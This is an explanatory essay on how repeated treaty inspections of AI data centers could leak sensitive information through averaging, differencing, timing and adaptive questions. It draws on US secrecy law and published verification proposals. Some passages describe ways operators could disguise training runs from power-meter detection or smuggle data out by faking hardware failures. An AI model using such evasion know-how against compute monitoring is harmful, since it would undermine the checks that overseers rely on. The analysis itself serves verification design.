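# The mosaic effect in repeated inspections of AI facilities

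## The mosaic effect and the inspection of AI facilities

The mosaic effect occurs when facts that are harmless individually together reveal something sensitive. The idea comes from American intelligence and secrecy law, where officials have long argued that a foreign intelligence service can piece together sensitive information from unremarkable details, such as the name of a university or a list of telegrams.

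The same worry applies to proposed inspections of AI data centers, which house the specialized chips used to train AI models. If states ever agree to limit or declare the training of powerful AI systems, they will want to check on one another, and data centers are the obvious place to do so. Inspectors would visit repeatedly, and although each visit might reveal very little, the visits together might reveal a great deal. No treaty provides for such inspections today, so nobody has observed the effect in an AI data center. The case for taking it seriously rests on law, the history of arms control, and reasoning about what records can show in combination.

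### Origins in American secrecy law

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. On joining, he signed a promise not to divulge classified information. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and offered a publisher the outline of a book about his own experiences. The government sued to make him submit his writing for review. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the promise, but only for classified information that had not already become public.

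The passage that later courts took up addressed a side question, whether judges should check that the CIA had classified a given fact properly. Chief Judge Haynsworth thought they should not, because the significance of one item often depends on knowing many others, and a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to somebody who has the whole scene in view. The court thus accepted a claim about who is fit to judge. It did not allow the CIA to suppress unclassified facts because of what they might reveal together, and Marchetti remained free to publish them. Judge Craven agreed with the outcome but did not accept that judges may never review a classification.

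Six years later, in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, turned Haynsworth's remark into a reason for withholding information. Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued because they believed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international messages. They asked only whether it had, and argued that a yes or no would reveal no circuits or techniques. Judge Robb called the argument naive. If a foreign government had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs, he reasoned, it could work out which circuits the agency was monitoring by learning whose messages had been acquired and whose had been missed. He wrote that intelligence gathering is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak and dagger. The court accepted that the government could refuse to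 confirm or deny any of the interceptions.

*Halkin* is the case closest to inspection, because the plaintiffs wanted only yes-or-no answers, and an arms inspector's pass or fail is also a yes-or-no answer.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA had paid universities and foundations for research on brainwashing and interrogation, under the code name MKULTRA. In 1977 requesters asked under the Freedom of Information Act who had done the work and where. The Court accepted that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom the law allowed the CIA's director to protect, and that he could also withhold the names of their institutions, since an observer who knew the field could often identify a researcher from the institution.

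Two further points in the opinion apply to inspections. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that merely explaining why something must stay secret could conceivably inform a foreign intelligence service, which is a problem for any facility manager who has to tell an inspector why a room is off limits. The Court also held that the CIA's earlier release of many institutions' names did not oblige it to release the rest. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but objected that the majority had stretched the term "intelligence source" beyond its natural limit when the government had another exemption available, for properly classified material.

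These decisions rest more on deference than on proof. In *Halkin* the government needed to show only a reasonable danger of exposure. In *Sims* the justices deferred to the director because he, unlike judges, knew the whole picture. The cases therefore establish that the inference is plausible enough for a court to leave to the executive, but not how often a rival service succeeds in drawing it. Critics accuse agencies of using the mosaic argument as a pretext for secrecy.

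### Classification by compilation

American classification policy includes the same idea as a rule that officials can apply to documents. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set the government's rules for national security secrets, permits officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items. The collection must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. This is called classification by compilation.

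The relationship must meet fairly demanding standards. An official with classification authority must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The information must fall into one of eight categories, and one of these, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of installations and infrastructure, would fit a large data center well. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law or spare an agency embarrassment. Finally, the United States government must own, produce or control the information. This requirement leaves a gap, because private companies own many of the data centers that a treaty would cover, and their business records do not become government information just because they would interest a rival state.

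In September 2025, the Department of Justice was still applying the order's standards in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act. Whether the order remains in force in late 2026 is less certain, because a president can replace an executive order by signing another. A treaty would need its own version of the rule in any case, because one state's classification order does not bind others.

### Why states might inspect AI data centers

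Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of advanced chips that work together in one place. Such a cluster needs a lot of power, cooling and fast networking, and depends on a semiconductor supply chain with few suppliers. A state would find a building full of chips and its power line much harder to hide than software.

The computation used in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times the seconds it lasts. An inspector who knows how many chips a building holds and how fast they are can therefore calculate, without reading any code, the most computation anyone could have used for training there in three months.

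A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy, sketches a bargain that could use this fact. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would ban runs above that size that were undeclared or unmonitored. Both could keep developing AI, but each would give up some of its ability to surprise the other in return for warning of what the other was doing. The contributor concedes that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no reason to give warning.

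An older difficulty with inspection is that inspectors can also spy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. On-site inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and they did not reach a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

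The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict helps explain why arms control is so rare, because the access that reassures one state also shows it where the other is vulnerable. The severity of the conflict depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in work that the War on the Rocks contributor draws on, compare missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to identify. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and it may stand in a plant full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centers share features of both. Like silos, they are large and fixed, but the same chips may serve a declared training run one month and commercial customers or an intelligence agency the next.

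In a hypothetical agreement, simpler than a real one would be, two states promise to declare every training run above a compute threshold. One of them has declared 20 facilities, and inspectors from the other visit each facility four times a year for ten years. That makes 80 visits a year, compared with the three or seven that Moscow and Washington disagreed over, and 800 visits in all. The state or company that runs a facility is the inspected party, and the state or body that checks it is the inspecting party. Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier.

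One of the 20 facilities, Site 1, holds 100,000 AI chips. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, that training uses 40 percent of that speed, and that the threshold is 10^26 operations. Site 1 then performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Visits are about 91 days apart, so the inspected party could start and finish a forbidden run between two of them, and an inspector who only walked through the halls would miss it. To be useful, each visit has to cover records from the three months before it. The agreement therefore requires the inspected party to account for all of Site 1's operations, quarter by quarter.

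### The answer and what comes with it

The treaty entitles the inspecting party to the answer to one question, the compliance question: did anyone at this facility carry out an undeclared training run above the threshold? Anything else the inspecting party can learn from an inspection is collateral information. A release is any item that leaves the facility because of an inspection, whether it is a log, a chip count, an inspector's memory of a corridor or a bare pass or fail. Releases carry both kinds of information.

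The War on the Rocks contributor describes the engineering task as separating the compliance signal from the secret, and proposes "filterability" as a design requirement. The compliance answer would have to be separable from other information by technical and institutional means, not just by the inspectors' promise to ignore what they should not have seen. The inspected party would also have to be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The contributor says it is conjecture whether anyone can build this for AI data centers against an adversary with the resources of a state.

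The separation can fail at Site 1 even when both sides behave well, as an example with invented figures shows. The report of the first visit gives the total of 100,000 chips, and a later report records that the declared training run occupies 70,000 of them. Meanwhile, the company that operates the site tells its investors that 24,000 chips there serve cloud customers. None of these disclosures is sensitive by itself, but subtraction leaves 6,000 chips unexplained. If the inspecting party already suspects that Site 1 does work for the military, it now has an estimate of how much. This is the additional relationship of section 1.7(e), which appears only when the disclosures are combined.

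The inference may be wrong, because the 6,000 chips could be spares or broken units. But if the remainder stays near 6,000 for two years, breakage becomes a less and less likely explanation.

The inspecting party may also have a legitimate interest in what the remaining 6,000 chips were doing. On the same assumptions, they would need about 16 months to reach the threshold. They could not have broken the agreement by themselves in any one quarter, so their activity in that quarter is collateral information. Over six quarters they could have, and an inspector would be right to ask whether they had worked on a single job throughout. Combining the inspection records would therefore expose a slow violation as well as the military work. A rule that simply stops the inspecting party from comparing its reports cannot protect the military work without also hiding a slow violation.

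A reviewer who judges each visit alone will miss all of this. The reviewer may be right that each report gives away no secret by itself, but that does not show that the reports are safe together. Over ten years, assuming one report per visit, the reviewer would make 800 such judgments. The 800 reports also form 319,600 pairs, about 95 percent of which join two different facilities, and a visit-by-visit review would examine none of them. Most pairs will reveal nothing, so the count measures how much the review leaves unexamined, not how much leaks.

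The inspected party is also worse placed than the CIA was in *Sims*. The justices supposed that the CIA director knew the whole picture and could therefore weigh a disclosure. An inspected party knows its own secrets but has only a rough idea of its rival's auxiliary information, meaning what the rival has gathered from other sources. Nor can it refuse to confirm or deny, as the NSA did in *Halkin*, because it has agreed to give yes-or-no answers.

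The quantity to watch is therefore cumulative leakage, which is all the collateral information the inspecting party can infer from every release so far combined. It grows in three ways.

The first is time. An inspecting party learns almost nothing from one note that a declared run was under way on the day of a visit, but it can begin to work out how long the laboratory's runs last and how quickly one follows another from 40 such notes from Site 1, read in order with the records in between. Existing records can also reveal more later. An inspecting party that keeps its files can reanalyze them in 2035 with whatever tools it has by then, so an inspected party has to allow for inferences that nobody can draw yet.

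Leakage also grows as more facilities are inspected. An inspecting party with reports on twenty facilities from the same quarter can see which sites go down together, and so estimate how reliable the country's computing power is and how much of it the state could use in an emergency.

Outside sources supply the rest, as the investor briefing did for Site 1. The War on the Rocks contributor lists power consumption, satellite imagery, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements as information that could turn even a narrow compliance result into evidence about when a laboratory will finish its next model. No such regime is in operation, so nobody has been able to test these reasoned predictions by comparing what an inspecting party could infer with what was true.

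### Where matters stood in late 2026

The closest things to an inspection regime are two company pledges and a diplomatic dialogue. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. These pledges give no government the right to enter another country's facilities, but they could still produce a small mosaic. An embedded evaluator would watch one company's work week after week, and an evaluation body with staff inside both companies would hold records on both.

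Governments have talked more about warning each other than about checking on each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a September 2026 summit to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's phrase for talks on AI, and that the White House expected it to meet by November. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). Beijing described the dialogue warmly in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

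By November the US had given some details of the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Before he left for Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted in late November that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

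None of these reported aims includes declaring facilities, counting chips or admitting inspectors. The incident channel is at least a step in that direction, because it rests on the same motive as the War on the Rocks bargain, a shared interest in not being surprised. But Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, a phrase that could easily be used against an inspectorate.

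Trade policy makes even a simple chip count more sensitive. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to the same VOA report. An exact count of the chips in Chinese data centers, taken to verify a treaty, would also show American officials how well those restrictions were working.

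## What a single inspection reveals

Three proposals describe what inspectors at a place like Site 1 would learn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets out six "layers" of checking, each of which could in principle verify a treaty alone. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside (network taps, and sensors for quantities such as power draw). The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and each state's own intelligence agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives more attention to tools that states could use now, such as counting chips and installing cameras. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford-led report, concentrates on how one state could prove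 facts about its computations to another without handing over the contents.

Much of the equipment in these proposals does not exist yet, so an inventory drawn from them lists what inspectors would probably want, not what any state has agreed to give. Intended releases are those the treaty would require. Incidental releases are what inspectors also see, hear and remember during the visit. Event releases happen when something goes wrong or someone refuses a request. The table gives the main examples. Its last two columns are estimates for a site like Site 1, since nobody has measured them.

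| Release | Compliance question | Collateral information | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of ownership | Where are the large clusters, and who controls them? | National computing capacity; possible military targets | Months to years |
| Chip count and serial numbers | Are the declared chips still here? | Purchases, replacements, gaps in export controls | Months |
| Building design check | Could the building hide another cluster? | Power and cooling limits, room to expand, weak points | Years |
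| Cameras and gate monitoring | Has anybody moved, added or altered chips? | Shift patterns, repairs, deliveries | Hours to days |
| Staff interviews | Do employees' accounts match the declarations? | Who does what, and how the teams are organized | Months |
| Power readings | Does the chips' activity fit the declared work? | When jobs start, stop and fail | Minutes to days |
| Records of chip use | Do the declared jobs account for all the chips' time? | Mix of work, length of runs, engineering efficiency | Days |
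| Attestation about a workload | Did this job run as declared? | That the job existed, and when | Days |
| What inspectors notice (incidental) | None | Equipment, layout, names, conversations | Varies |
| Refusal, delay or fault (event) | Is the inspected party cooperating? | Where the sensitive places are | With each event |

Leaked information stays useful for longer when what it describes changes slowly. A floor plan that an inspector memorizes in the first year will still be accurate in the tenth. A list of the jobs running on a given Tuesday is out of date by the weekend, but the inspector gets a new one at the next visit.

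### What the treaty asks for

Baker and colleagues want the inspected party to declare which large clusters it owns and how it uses them. The declaration of use would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code. They propose that in routine checks, software test this material inside hardware that both parties trust and output only the result, so that nobody on the inspecting side reads it.

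They consider the declaration of ownership less sensitive, because a rival cannot build a model from a list of buildings. They admit that a rival could use the list to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent supports sharing locations, but it is less reassuring about the inside of a building, where inspectors would also go.

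On site, the inspectors check that the declared chips are present. Scher and Thiergart propose that they look for a random sample of the chips on a register, each with its own identifier. If 1,000 of Site 1's 100,000 chips had gone missing, inspectors who looked for 299 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling reduces the inspectors' work, but the inspected party must still compile a complete register from which to draw the sample. If the serial numbers also show a chip's model and approximate age, the register doubles as a purchase history.

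The check on the building itself follows a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They compare a plant with its declared design, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Inspectors at a data center would look for rooms that could hold undeclared chips. To be sure there are none, they would need to understand the power supply and cooling, which also show how far the site could grow and what an attacker would have to disable.

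Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, and to watch the gates jointly with the inspected party. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check the cameras on site, as the IAEA does. A camera pointed at a rack still records the technicians who repair it and how often they come.

Baker and colleagues' case for interviews rests on the number of people who would have to keep a false story consistent. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The parties would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, and all interviews would last equally long so that their length would not expose a whistleblower. Because the inspected party might send stand-ins, the inspecting party would look up interviewees' publications and social media and test whether each knew what someone in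 that job should know. The treaty would therefore require the inspecting party to combine inspection data with public sources. This would give it a verified list of key staff and their roles, which could help companies or intelligence services recruit them.

Records of chip use can force an honest party to give up a trade secret. The unit of measurement is the chip-hour, meaning one chip available for one hour, and Site 1 has about 218 million of them in a quarter. In one method that Baker and colleagues outline, inspectors divide the number of operations in a declared job by the number that one chip could perform in an hour if the job ran efficiently. The result is the number of chip-hours the job accounts for. Inspectors have to assume high efficiency because otherwise the site could finish the job faster than it admitted and use the spare time for a hidden run.

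Suppose Site 1's declared run occupied 70,000 chips for the whole quarter, at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier. The inspectors, not knowing that figure, assume 50 percent, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training. At that speed, the declared run would account for only 56,000 chips. The other 14,000 could have done about half of a forbidden run, so the inspectors have to ask about them. The site has done nothing wrong, but the easiest way for it to prove this is to show that its engineers only reach 40 percent, which a competitor would like to know.

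Baker and colleagues anticipate the false alarm. They suggest that inspectors estimate the achievable efficiency more carefully or help the site reach it, but concede that such help would transfer technology.

An attestation about a workload reveals much less. A chip could sign a certificate that a job ran with the declared code and data, or a trusted cluster could rerun random segments of the job and compare the results. The answer can be as little as one bit, a yes or no. Baker and colleagues note that full models or datasets may take terabytes to copy, but that an output of a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm or a little training data. Even a single bit confirms that there was a job to check. One safeguard they describe against deleted certificates is for chips to keep a secure count of how many they have issued, and the inspecting party could learn from that count roughly how many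 jobs the site runs.

### What inspectors notice anyway

An inspector walking to Site 1's chip hall might notice that half of it is empty, that the new racks have liquid cooling, or that a contractor's van belongs to a firm known for military work. These details don't show whether the site is complying, but the inspector could not easily avoid seeing them.

Baker and colleagues recommend escorts, which nuclear inspections have used for decades. An escort can choose the route and forbid photographs, but cannot make an inspector forget what they saw. AI agents are attractive as auditors partly because the inspected party could have the agents' memory wiped afterwards, though Baker and colleagues do not claim that such agents are reliable enough yet. For human auditors who design new tests as they go, Baker and colleagues would limit how much information each intermediate result contains. The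 most extreme measure they mention, taken from Harack and colleagues, is physically isolating volunteers.

Long postings make the problem worse. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under a 1987 treaty. For thirteen years, Americans watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned missile. People who do that for years can hardly avoid learning how busy the factory is.

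Andersson Sundén and colleagues also worry about pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They treat this as a problem of keeping staff, but it is also a secrecy problem, because the people best able to inspect an AI data center are the people its competitors would most like to hire, and they would remember what they had seen.

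### Refusals, delays and faults

Unlike the NSA in *Halkin*, an inspected party is obliged to answer. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation and let the inspecting party presume that the other side is hiding a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

Refusing entry reveals information even without such a rule. Suppose an inspecting party thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a particular room at Site 1 holds military work. It expects the site to refuse entry 80 percent of the time if the room holds military work and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because of a safety problem. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to other estimates. After a refusal, the probability of military work rises to 64 percent. After an ordinary visit, it falls to about 2 percent, so allowing entry also reveals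 information.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often the site refuses entry to rooms with nothing to hide. If it refused entry to these innocent rooms half the time, a refusal would raise the probability that a room hides something only from 10 to 15 percent. If it refused entry to innocent and suspect rooms equally often, the inspecting party would learn nothing from a refusal. But inspectors cannot check very much at a site that routinely closes innocent rooms, and a treaty that punished refusals would discourage the practice. The inspected party might explain each refusal instead, but the explanation can itself reveal the secret, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Sims*.

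Delays and faults have a similar effect. If inspectors always wait twenty minutes at one door and never at the others, they will guess that staff are tidying something away. A camera that fails on the night of a large delivery will attract suspicion, whatever caused the failure.

Ambiguous evidence can also lead to larger releases of information. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting party respond to it in steps, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation of the suspect area. After that, the tests could output more information, and eventually inspectors might read the code directly, which they acknowledge would break confidentiality. They think the burden of this process gives the inspected party a reason to be careful. The process also gives an inspecting party that wants to see the code a reason to call evidence ambiguous, so it matters a good deal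 who decides what counts as ambiguous.

Even the timing of a visit can reveal information. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose monitoring compute continuously and sending inspectors when the data show an anomaly or a state requests a visit, in addition to routine visits to the most important facilities. Any outsider who learned of an extra visit would know that something at the site had looked wrong.

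### How the proposals protect secrets

Baker and colleagues would limit what an inspection reveals mainly by controlling its outputs. A trusted cluster would take in large amounts of the inspected party's data but release only a small, agreed result, and the inspected party would monitor the cluster's communications. Inspectors would read power meter logs on site, under supervision, and the site's owner could open a random sample of the meters to check for spying equipment.

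Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers of these safeguards until research makes substantial progress. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related hardware security. These technologies are meant to keep data private while a chip processes it. If the hardware that should release one bit can be hacked, more information could get out than the official output contains.

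Scher and Thiergart are more willing to rely on physical access instead of technology. They estimate that states could start inspecting chips in person within a year, whereas having chips report their location remotely would take two to four years. Verification could therefore begin sooner, but the earliest inspections would probably leak the most information. An inspector sees the building, while a chip that reports its own location may reveal only its general region.

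Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures, code and weights would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons, so they favor a check that needs no access to code. Sites would arrange chips in small groups whose outside connections are too slow for a large training run but fast enough to answer users' text queries. Inspectors could verify the wiring with visits and cameras. The restriction would hamper some permitted work, such as generating video.

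Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Their plan for data centers combines narrow-purpose verification hardware at each site with a separate, mutually verified data center that would run privacy-preserving computations. They think this could be possible within a few years if states made a serious effort.

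Their best practices also include the much simpler measure of keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. This prevents some incidental releases. If Site 1 stood next to a naval dockyard, every inspector would pass the dockyard four times a year, and the escorts would have to close roads and cover windows, which would itself show which days mattered. An isolated site would have less to hide on the way in, so there would be less need to refuse anything.

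Separate siting does not protect secrets inside the chip hall, such as the military work that might occupy 6,000 of Site 1's chips. The state could move that work to another building, but that building would either fall under the treaty or need an exemption, which would mark it as important. Separate siting is also in tension with another of Scher and Thiergart's ideas, that states should gather their AI chips into fewer facilities to make monitoring easier. With fewer buildings, each would house more kinds of work, so a single visit could reveal more. States could follow both pieces of advice by building a few large, isolated sites and keeping military computing out of them, but this option is mostly unavailable for sites that already exist.

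### One visit or many

All three proposals include recurring inspections or checks, but they treat repetition mainly as a way to catch violations. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting party check compliance periodically, as often as the states choose. They describe a tradeoff between speed and cost, in which detecting a violation several times sooner costs roughly as many times more. Their confidentiality limits apply to the output of each test, which does not cap the total output, because that also depends on the number of tests.

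One suggestion is to store programs securely until analysts have better methods for spotting disguised ones. This might deter a violation that takes years, but the stored programs would also be the best place to look for old secrets with new tools.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method designed so that later inspections depend on an earlier one. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are answering users' queries rather than training a model, and records the chips' power draw while they do so. After that, the inspector checks only that the power draw stays close to that baseline, so access to the code is needed only once. But the later readings can be interpreted only with the earlier record, and a reviewer who judged a later visit by itself would see numbers that looked harmless.

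Harack and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to demonstrate compliance is believed to make a state less secure. This general description applies equally to an inspector's first and fortieth visits to Site 1, and does not establish which visit harms the inspected party more.

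## How repeated visits to one facility add up

The fortieth visit to Site 1 can reveal more than the first even if it produces the same kind of report, because the inspecting party can compare the new report with 39 old ones. Privacy researchers have studied such comparisons closely because they can reveal facts about individuals from databases that publish only totals. The same techniques would work on inspection reports, though some depend on conditions that an AI data center may not meet.

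### Averaging

Suppose the two states agree to blur Site 1's efficiency, which is 40 percent of peak speed and which its engineers would rather keep secret. Each report gives the efficiency with a new random error whose typical size (its standard deviation) is 10 percent of the true figure, or 4 percentage points. One report might give 37 percent and the next 45, and a rival whose own chips reach 42 percent could not tell from either one whether it was ahead.

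The average of the reports is much more accurate than a single report because random errors partly cancel. Its typical error is the error of one report divided by the square root of the number of reports. With a 10 percent error in each report, the average after 40 visits is typically off by 10/√40, or about 1.6 percent, which is roughly 0.6 points either side of the truth. The rival can then be fairly sure that it is ahead. Much of the protection is lost early, since the error has already fallen to 3.2 percent after ten visits.

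This is mathematically proven, provided that the true figure stays the same, the errors average zero, and the error at one visit is unrelated to the error at the next. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve. If the meter always read 5 percent too high, averaging the readings from 40 visits would remove most of the random error but leave the 5 percent.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe a more important error of this kind in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* Inspectors might try to estimate a site's computation from its electricity use. Random noise in the meter would average out over repeated readings. But the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. A lot of computation at low energy per operation can draw the same power as a little at high energy per operation, and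 watching for longer does not separate them. Repeated readings would therefore give inspectors a very good estimate of Site 1's electricity use and a much worse one of its computation.

The other weak assumption is that the figure stays the same. If Site 1's efficiency rose steadily from 35 to 45 percent over the ten years, the plain average would be about 40, which would be wrong at nearly every visit. A competent analyst would fit a trend line instead. With 40 evenly spaced reports, the line would give the efficiency at the last visit with an error of about 3.1 percent, twice that of the plain average. It would also give the yearly rate of improvement to within about half a percent, which a competitor might value more. A sudden change protects the site more than a gradual one. If new chips changed the efficiency in the eighth year, only the eight reports since then would describe the new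 equipment, and their average would have an error of 3.5 percent.

Repeating the same random error whenever someone asks the same question does not stop an analyst from averaging it away, because the analyst can ask different questions that have the same answer. Asghar and Kaafar (2019) showed this in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* for the method behind TableBuilder, an online tool for querying the Australian census. The method adds a small random error to each count and repeats the error whenever two questions pick out the same people. An analyst could count a suburb's residents by adding men to women, or by adding people under forty to everyone else. The true totals are equal, but each group has its own error, so the errors average away over many such splits.

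Asghar and Kaafar tested this on synthetic data because the real census data is so sensitive. When answers could be off by at most 2, they needed 400 questions to recover each exact count. Inspectors at Site 1 could break down the number of chips in use by hall, model or customer type. Ten breakdowns at each of 40 visits would also make 400 questions, though a treaty might not permit that many.

### Differencing

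Inspectors can also learn how a site's chip use is changing by subtracting one report from another, even if each report seems harmless alone. Suppose trusted hardware does Site 1's accounting and shows inspectors only a running total of chip-hours used since the agreement began, with no details of particular jobs. The total is 150 million at the end of the first quarter and 340 million at the end of the second, so Site 1 used 190 million in the second quarter. About 218 million were available in each quarter, so use rose from 69 to 87 percent of capacity.

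The extra 40 million chip-hours equal about 18,000 chips running continuously for three months, which suggests that a large run began. At 40 percent efficiency, it would have performed about 5.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the treaty's threshold. The run would not have broken the agreement, so its existence is collateral information.

Inspectors can be certain of the subtraction but not of what explains the difference. Site 1 might have signed up a large cloud customer or repaired a cooling fault that had idled a hall. Inspectors would have to choose between these explanations using other evidence, such as the date of a declaration.

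Random error protects against a single subtraction better than against averaging, because subtraction combines the errors. If each running total carried an independent error of 10 million chip-hours, the estimated rise from one quarter to the next would have an error of about 22 million, which leaves real doubt about a true rise of 40 million. If use stayed high for another year, the doubt would mostly disappear, because the total would keep growing while the error stayed the same size.

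Withholding small numbers is a weaker defense. Asghar and Kaafar describe a database that doesn't report small counts. An analyst can still find the count for a small group by subtracting the count of everybody outside it from the count of everybody. In the same way, if one report gave the use of all of Site 1 and another covered every hall but one, inspectors could work out the use of the hall the inspected party left out.

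### Timing

Dates are hard to keep vague because inspectors need many of them. If a treaty requires a state to declare large training runs in advance, the state has to reveal when they start. Suppose a state declares runs at Site 1 starting in March and October of one year and May of the next, and large deliveries of chips arrive two months before each. The runs start seven months apart, so if inspectors see another large delivery in October of the second year, they can expect a December run before the state declares it.

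Three runs could fit this pattern by chance, but a laboratory that kept to it for ten years would start about 17. Inspectors who know that the site's runs normally last three months would also notice one that stopped after five weeks, and might guess that it had failed. The War on the Rocks article predicts that even a sequence of aggregate attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, which is plausible but untested.

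Hardware failures also follow patterns over time. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data center. The inspecting party would receive only commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that fix a record's content without showing it. Cankaya and colleagues worry that an operator could smuggle out information by faking hardware failures, so they suggest screening for suspicious failure rates, which requires inspectors to know the ordinary rate.

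Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on figures Meta published on training Llama 3. That would be about 48 failures a day at Site 1, or 4,400 a quarter. Chance would usually move a quarterly count of that size by about 1.5 percent. If the failure rate per chip stayed constant, 6,000 extra chips would raise the count by 6 percent, enough for inspectors to suspect an expansion. But inspectors would have trouble telling an expansion from aging, because old chips may fail more often than new ones and Cankaya and colleagues found no failure data for data centers that mainly answer users' queries.

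Timing also helps inspectors with the compliance question. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular beat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated using a power meter to detect this beat. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise found defeated it in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but in only about 13 percent of runs when the observation lasted a whole day. A treaty that shortened observation to protect the inspected party would therefore make disguised training harder to detect.

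The speed of the beat depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each step, the hardware and how engineers divide the work among chips. If the meter at Site 1 recorded 0.9 beats per second at one visit and 0.6 at the next, inspectors would have reason to think that the laboratory had started a different run or changed its equipment, but they could not tell which from the beat alone. Kimpson and colleagues tested only whether the method could detect training, and they used simulated power data, so their results do not show that inspectors could read a model's size from a meter.

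### Choosing the next question

Inspectors learn far more from yes-or-no answers when they choose each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose they want to know how many of Site 1's 100,000 chips are working on the declared run, and may ask about any threshold. They ask whether the number is above 50,000. If it is, they ask about 75,000, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten answers divide the range into 2^10, or 1,024, parts, which is enough to find the number to within about 100 chips, and seventeen answers would give it exactly.

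If the treaty fixes the threshold, inspectors cannot search like this. Asking 40 times whether anyone exceeded 10^26 undeclared operations shows only which side of the line Site 1 was on at each visit. Adding random error to the measurement would weaken this protection. Suppose the site's true figure were always 10 percent below the line. Exact measurements would produce 40 noes and conceal the distance. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent, about one visit in six would produce a false "yes", and the share of false answers over 40 visits would show roughly how close to the line the site operates.

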